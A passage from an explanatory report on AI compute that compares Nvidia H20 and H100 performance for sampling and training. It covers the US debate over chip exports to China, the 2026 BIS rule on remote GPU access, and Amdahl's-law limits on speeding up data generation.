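In ordinary training, each machine computes gradients from its part of the batch, and all the machines must combine them before every weight update. For a 32-billion-parameter student, the gradients occupy about 64 GB at two bytes each. Sending them once over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than eight minutes, and a fine-tuning run can have thousands of updates. Links inside a data centre are hundreds of times faster. Newer methods let machines train separately for many steps before combining their results, which makes training over the internet possible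 but still much harder than sampling.

Reinforcement learning falls between the two, because the machines generating samples need fresh weights but don't exchange gradients. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way. Contributors' computers around the world generated attempts at problems, while other machines updated the weights and sent the new versions back to the contributors. The two groups of machines didn't wait for each other, so some attempts came from slightly outdated weights.

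### The H20's arithmetic and memory

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, as City Journal recounts. The company cut the chip's arithmetic speed to stay within the rules but kept the memory fast.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, trillion FLOP per second | 989 | 148 |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 |
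| Memory, GB | 80 | 96 |
| FLOP the chip can do per byte it reads | 295 | 37 |

The chip's performance follows from the last row. During decoding, the chip reads each two-byte weight once per step and uses it in two operations for each trace. With B simultaneous traces, it therefore does B operations per byte of weights. An H100 needs 295 simultaneous traces to use all of its arithmetic capacity on the weights, while an H20 needs only 37.

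Below 37 traces, memory speed limits both chips, and the H20 is 4.0 ÷ 3.35 = 1.19 times as fast as the H100. This is probably where the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, got its figure that the H20 is 20% faster at inference (cited in The Monexus, 2026).

However, generating training data favours large batches, at which the H20 loses its lead. The estimates below apply Prime Intellect's formulas to an eight-GPU server running a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 5,000 tokens of earlier text per trace, and assume perfectly efficient software.

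| Tokens per second | H100 server | H20 server | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, 16 traces at once | 5,000 | 6,000 | 119% |
| Decoding, 128 traces | 14,800 | 10,500 | 71% |
| Decoding, 400 traces | 17,500 | 10,500 | 60% |
| Training | 41,200 | 6,200 | 15% |

The H20 keeps 60% of the H100's speed for large-batch sampling but only 15% for training. A company that owned both would do best to sample on its H20s and keep its H100s for training. The H800 matches the H100's arithmetic and memory speeds. If the same ratios held for DeepSeek's models, generating R1's dataset would have taken about 8,000 hours on H20s instead of 5,000 on H800s. Fine-tuning the 32B student would have taken roughly 8,000 to 11,000 hours on H20s instead of 1,200 to 1,700 on H800s.

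Slow chips can still train small models. *Deep Reasoning Translation via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and Zhou, 2025) describes DeepTrans, a 7-billion-parameter model that Tencent trained on H20s to translate literature from English to Chinese. Fine-tuning on 4,000 translations by DeepSeek-R1 took about one GPU hour. Reinforcement learning took about 2,000 GPU hours on sixteen H20s. Eight ran only DeepSeek-V3, which graded the model's translations. The other eight trained the model and presumably also generated those translations, in which case more than half of the GPU hours went to inference. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o rated the original Qwen model's translations 3.62 and DeepTrans's 4.21.

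### The argument over selling it

The case for banning the H20 was that inference had become part of making better models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that US policy had treated pretraining as the main source of progress, while reasoning models, agents and automated research were making inference more important. With more inference chips, a company can generate more traces and sample more attempts in reinforcement learning. China's computing infrastructure is also fragmented, according to ChinaTalk, which matters less for inference than for training. SYNTHETIC-2 supports that point, since strangers' machines in different countries could share the sampling.

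Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* counts more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, awaiting export to ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies. Together they would have had the arithmetic capacity of 195,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 1.55 million. The think tank also reports finding H20s at a Tencent site for training a large model, which it considers a probable violation of the existing rules.

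Leicht replies in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* that a country that can import only H20s lacks the chips to build a competitive frontier model. On this view, the H20 is for deploying AI rather than developing it. Earlier US policy aimed to keep China from building frontier models without holding back its general growth. Banning a chip sold for inference would suggest that the United States had dropped that distinction.

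The technical part of this reply is weaker when so many chips arrive. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H20s could do all the arithmetic in V3-Base's pretraining in about a week. Coordinating that many chips would lower their efficiency, and newer frontier models need far more compute than V3-Base did, so training on H20s would be expensive but possible. Chinese companies also had better chips, and each H20 that took over sampling or customer service could free one of them for training.

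The US government changed its position on H20 exports to China several times. According to AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge*, it reportedly paused plans for new limits in spring 2025 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. It blocked sales anyway, as Phenomenal World (2025) recounts, then approved them again in August.

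President Trump later approved sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Under this policy, BIS judges such sales case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse them. To qualify for this review, a chip must fall below limits on processing power and memory bandwidth. Because the H200 is good at both training and decoding, the question of whether to sell China a chip suited mainly to inference became much less important.

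Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls alone probably cannot decide who develops AI, because algorithms are improving, enforcement has gaps and the grey market is growing fast. It suggests combining them with other measures, including control over access to inference.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance got access to the chips, which are from a newer generation than the H200, through a data centre in Norway and a subsidiary in Singapore.

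BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company therefore needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary but not to rent out time on them.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this exception. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

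- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes.
- Data centres that already provide that much must obtain a licence within 90 days or face possible export restrictions.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also need licences, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

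TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 has about 15,800 TPP and a B200 about 36,000, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s. ByteDance's chips in Norway would total about six times the threshold.

A tenant just below the threshold could still generate a lot of training data. At DeepSeek's rate, 750 H200s would recreate R1's dataset in about seven hours and generate around 460 billion tokens in a month. Pretraining V3-Base on the same chips would take more than four months. The rule therefore restricts large training runs much more than making a fine-tuning dataset.

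It also adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to share work and data as a unified whole. Separate sites can sample from a fixed teacher without being networked this way, and it may be hard to say whether they count as one data centre.

Another gap is that TPP measures only arithmetic, while memory bandwidth often limits decoding. A group of chips with the H20's specifications would have more than five times the total memory bandwidth of a group of H200s with the same total TPP. The January rule had also capped memory bandwidth.

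The early effects went beyond sampling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused related loans. Nanos and colleagues also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had already reached China. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

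### How much extra sampling hardware can help

Suppose sampling takes a share s of a project's GPU hours, and the developer adds enough serving hardware to do that part k times as fast. The rest of the work takes as long as before, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k).

As k grows, the factor approaches 1/(1 − s), a limit known as Amdahl's law. If sampling takes 78% of the hours, making it twice as fast makes the whole project 1.6 times as fast, and making it ten times as fast makes the project 3.4 times as fast. Even with unlimited serving hardware, the project can't run more than about 4.5 times as fast.

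| Project | Sampling's share of GPU hours | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| R1's post-training, counting only the sampling for its fine-tuning data | 3.4% | 1.04 |
| The same, also counting sampling during reinforcement learning | 71–90% | 3.4–10 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student and its dataset | 75–81% | 4–5 |
| All six students and their dataset | 41–51% | 1.7–2.0 |
| R1 including V3-Base's pretraining, with all sampling counted | 4–5% | 1.05 |
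| Trinity Large's synthetic data and pretraining | 7–70% | 1.1–3.3 |

The limit depends on what counts as part of the project. Unlimited serving hardware could have cut the time to produce the 32B student by three quarters or more. It would hardly have affected R1's schedule unless it could also take over the sampling inside reinforcement learning. The second row assumes that this sampling took 70% to 90% of the time in the reinforcement learning runs, the range in the measurements that Gholipour and colleagues cite.

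Reaching that higher limit requires hardware that can keep up with the changing weights. R1-Zero's sampling software needed about 671 GB of new weights every 18 minutes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link carries that in under a minute, while a one-gigabit link takes an hour and a half. H20s in the same building as the training chips could have helped, but volunteers at home would have fallen further behind with each update.

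Adding machines also doesn't shorten an individual attempt. At 50 tokens a second, a 30,000-token attempt takes ten minutes no matter how many GPUs are free. So extra hardware soon stops helping unless sampling and training run asynchronously.

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning run gives a more direct estimate. Its training servers spent three quarters of their time waiting for attempts to be generated, so unlimited sampling capacity could have made the run at most four times as fast.

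Sampling takes a larger share of the total time on harder problems because fewer traces pass the filter. If one trace in twenty had passed DeepSeek's filter, instead of perhaps one in two, the same dataset would have taken about 50,000 GPU hours. Sampling would then account for 97% of the time needed to produce the 32B student, and the largest possible speed-up would be about 35-fold. A developer with spare serving hardware can therefore gain more by attempting problems its teacher rarely solves than by producing an easier dataset sooner.
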